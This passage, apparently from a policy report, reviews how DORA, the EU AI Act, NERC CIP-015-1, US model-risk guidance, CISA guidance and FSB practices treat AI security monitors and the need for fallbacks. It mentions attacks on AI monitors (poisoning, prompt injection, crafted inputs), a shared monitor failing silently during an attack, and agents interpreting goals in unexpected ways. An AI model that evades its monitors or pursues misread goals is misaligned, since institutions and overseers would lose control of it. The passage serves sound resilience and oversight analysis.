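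Adrian and colleagues give the clearest warning about AI defences, in a note that presents their own views and not necessarily the IMF's. They say that weaknesses in AI systems can create new openings for attackers and that AI defences may not fully offset the new risks. They also list common-mode failures, in which one cause disables many institutions together, among the dangers of relying on widely deployed models, but they don't estimate how likely such a failure is.

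The FSB's final guidance, published on 15 October, also covers AI that acts on its own. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The FSB dropped the draft's advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. These points apply to any agent, including a monitor that can block payments.

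Exercises have so far also focused on attackers. The FSB's draft describes a library of scenarios that British financial firms use to test their resilience. In one scenario added in 2026, an attacker uses AI to get past a firm's internal controls, create staff accounts and steal through them. Firms could add a companion scenario in which the monitor they all use reports nothing unusual during such an attack.

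### What the rules require

Some of the rules that apply to an AI monitor are binding and others are only advice. In Europe, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms, and the AI Act covers AI systems according to how they are used. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets binding standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. The US guidance on banks' models, CISA's guidance on operational technology and the FSB's sound practices are voluntary.

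| Rule or guidance | Status | Date | Fallback if the AI monitor fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Binding on EU financial firms | In application since 17 January 2025 | Required for critical or important functions, through continuity and exit plans |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on high-risk AI only | From 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III | Resilience required; a backup is one permitted way to achieve it |
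| NERC CIP-015-1 | Binding on larger grid operators | From 1 October 2028 for control centres, 1 October 2030 for other sites it covers | None required for the monitoring itself |
| US model-risk guidance | Advice to banks | Revised April 2026 | None required |
| CISA and partner agencies | Advice to operators of industrial equipment | December 2025 | Recommended: conventional automation or manual operation |
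| FSB sound practices | Advice to financial firms | Draft June 2026, final October 2026 | Recommended in the draft: another supplier or manual operation |

DORA comes closest to forbidding reliance on a single model. Article 10 requires financial firms to have mechanisms that detect unusual activity promptly and identify "potential material single points of failure". These mechanisms must provide "multiple layers of control", and firms must test them regularly. Some small firms follow simpler rules.

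DORA does not say that the layers must be independent. A bank could count an email filter, a fraud assistant and a log reader as three layers even if they all use the same language model. A supervisor could reply that the model is a single point of failure, and DORA's text would support this. But the bank first has to know that the three products share a model.

DORA also covers suppliers. Before a firm signs a contract for a critical or important function, Article 29 requires it to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already depends on the same supplier elsewhere. The firm must weigh alternatives, such as using several suppliers, but it doesn't have to choose them. Article 28 requires an exit strategy with a plan for moving the service to another supplier or in-house. This strategy suits a planned move over several months. If a model suddenly becomes unavailable,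 the firm has to rely on its continuity plan, which DORA requires it to test at least once a year for critical functions.

European authorities can also supervise the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, mainly providers of cloud services, data and IT support. When a bank uses a language model through one of the listed cloud providers, the authorities supervise the provider but not necessarily the model.

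Article 15 of the AI Act covers most of the attacks described in earlier sections. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their outputs and, where appropriate, to include measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It doesn't name prompt injection, though its general wording probably includes it. Systems that keep learning in use must also have safeguards against their own biased outputs corrupting later inputs. The Article permits backups but doesn't require them, stating that robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which may include backup or fail-safe plans.

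Most security monitors fall outside this Article because the Act doesn't class them as high-risk. Annex III's high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. But Recital 55 says that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components. A recital guides interpretation but isn't binding. The word "solely" means that a model that looks for intruders on a grid might still be high-risk if it also detects overheating transformers and switches them off.

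Banks have a similar exception. Annex III includes AI that assesses whether people are creditworthy, but it exempts systems used to detect financial fraud. A bank's fraud scorer is therefore not subject to the high-risk duties unless the bank also uses the score to decide who gets a loan. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

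In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk that asked American banks for independent validation, continuing checks on performance and "effective challenge", which means criticism from informed people who have no stake in the model. In April 2026, regulators replaced it with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI. The new version still covers a numerical fraud scorer but not a language model that closes alarms, even though the tests in earlier sections suggest that the language model needs more checking. The bank's general duty to manage its risks still applies to both.

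The FSB's practices could fill part of this gap, but they are options for firms to choose from, not an international standard. The draft advises firms to record their exposure to AI suppliers and to include concentration in their continuity plans for important uses. If a supplier won't provide enough information about its model, the firm should add tests and human oversight, restrict the model to less important work, or decide not to use it. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that some of the practices would help with frontier models, although the FSB did not write them for that purpose.

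On the North American grid, NERC's standard CIP-015-1 requires operators to monitor traffic inside the protected networks of their more important control systems, not only at the boundary. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved it in June 2025 and told NERC to extend it to some access-control systems outside those networks. Operators must collect data on network activity, use "one or more" methods to detect anomalies and "one or more" to evaluate them, and protect the relevant records from deletion or alteration. The standard neither requires nor forbids AI, so a utility could comply with a single AI model as its detection method, provided it also had a way to evaluate what the model found. Other NERC standards require recovery plans for the control systems.

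The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners recommends more than the binding standard requires, but it is voluntary. Its four principles are to understand AI, to consider whether each use in operational technology is justified, to set up governance and testing, and to build in oversight and fail-safe measures. It advises operators to ask equipment vendors what AI their products contain, which is the only practical way for a utility to discover that its relays and its network monitor depend on the same model. It also recommends that AI systems fail without disrupting critical operations. An American utility can meet the binding standard by relying on one AI monitor, without the fallback that the guidance recommends.
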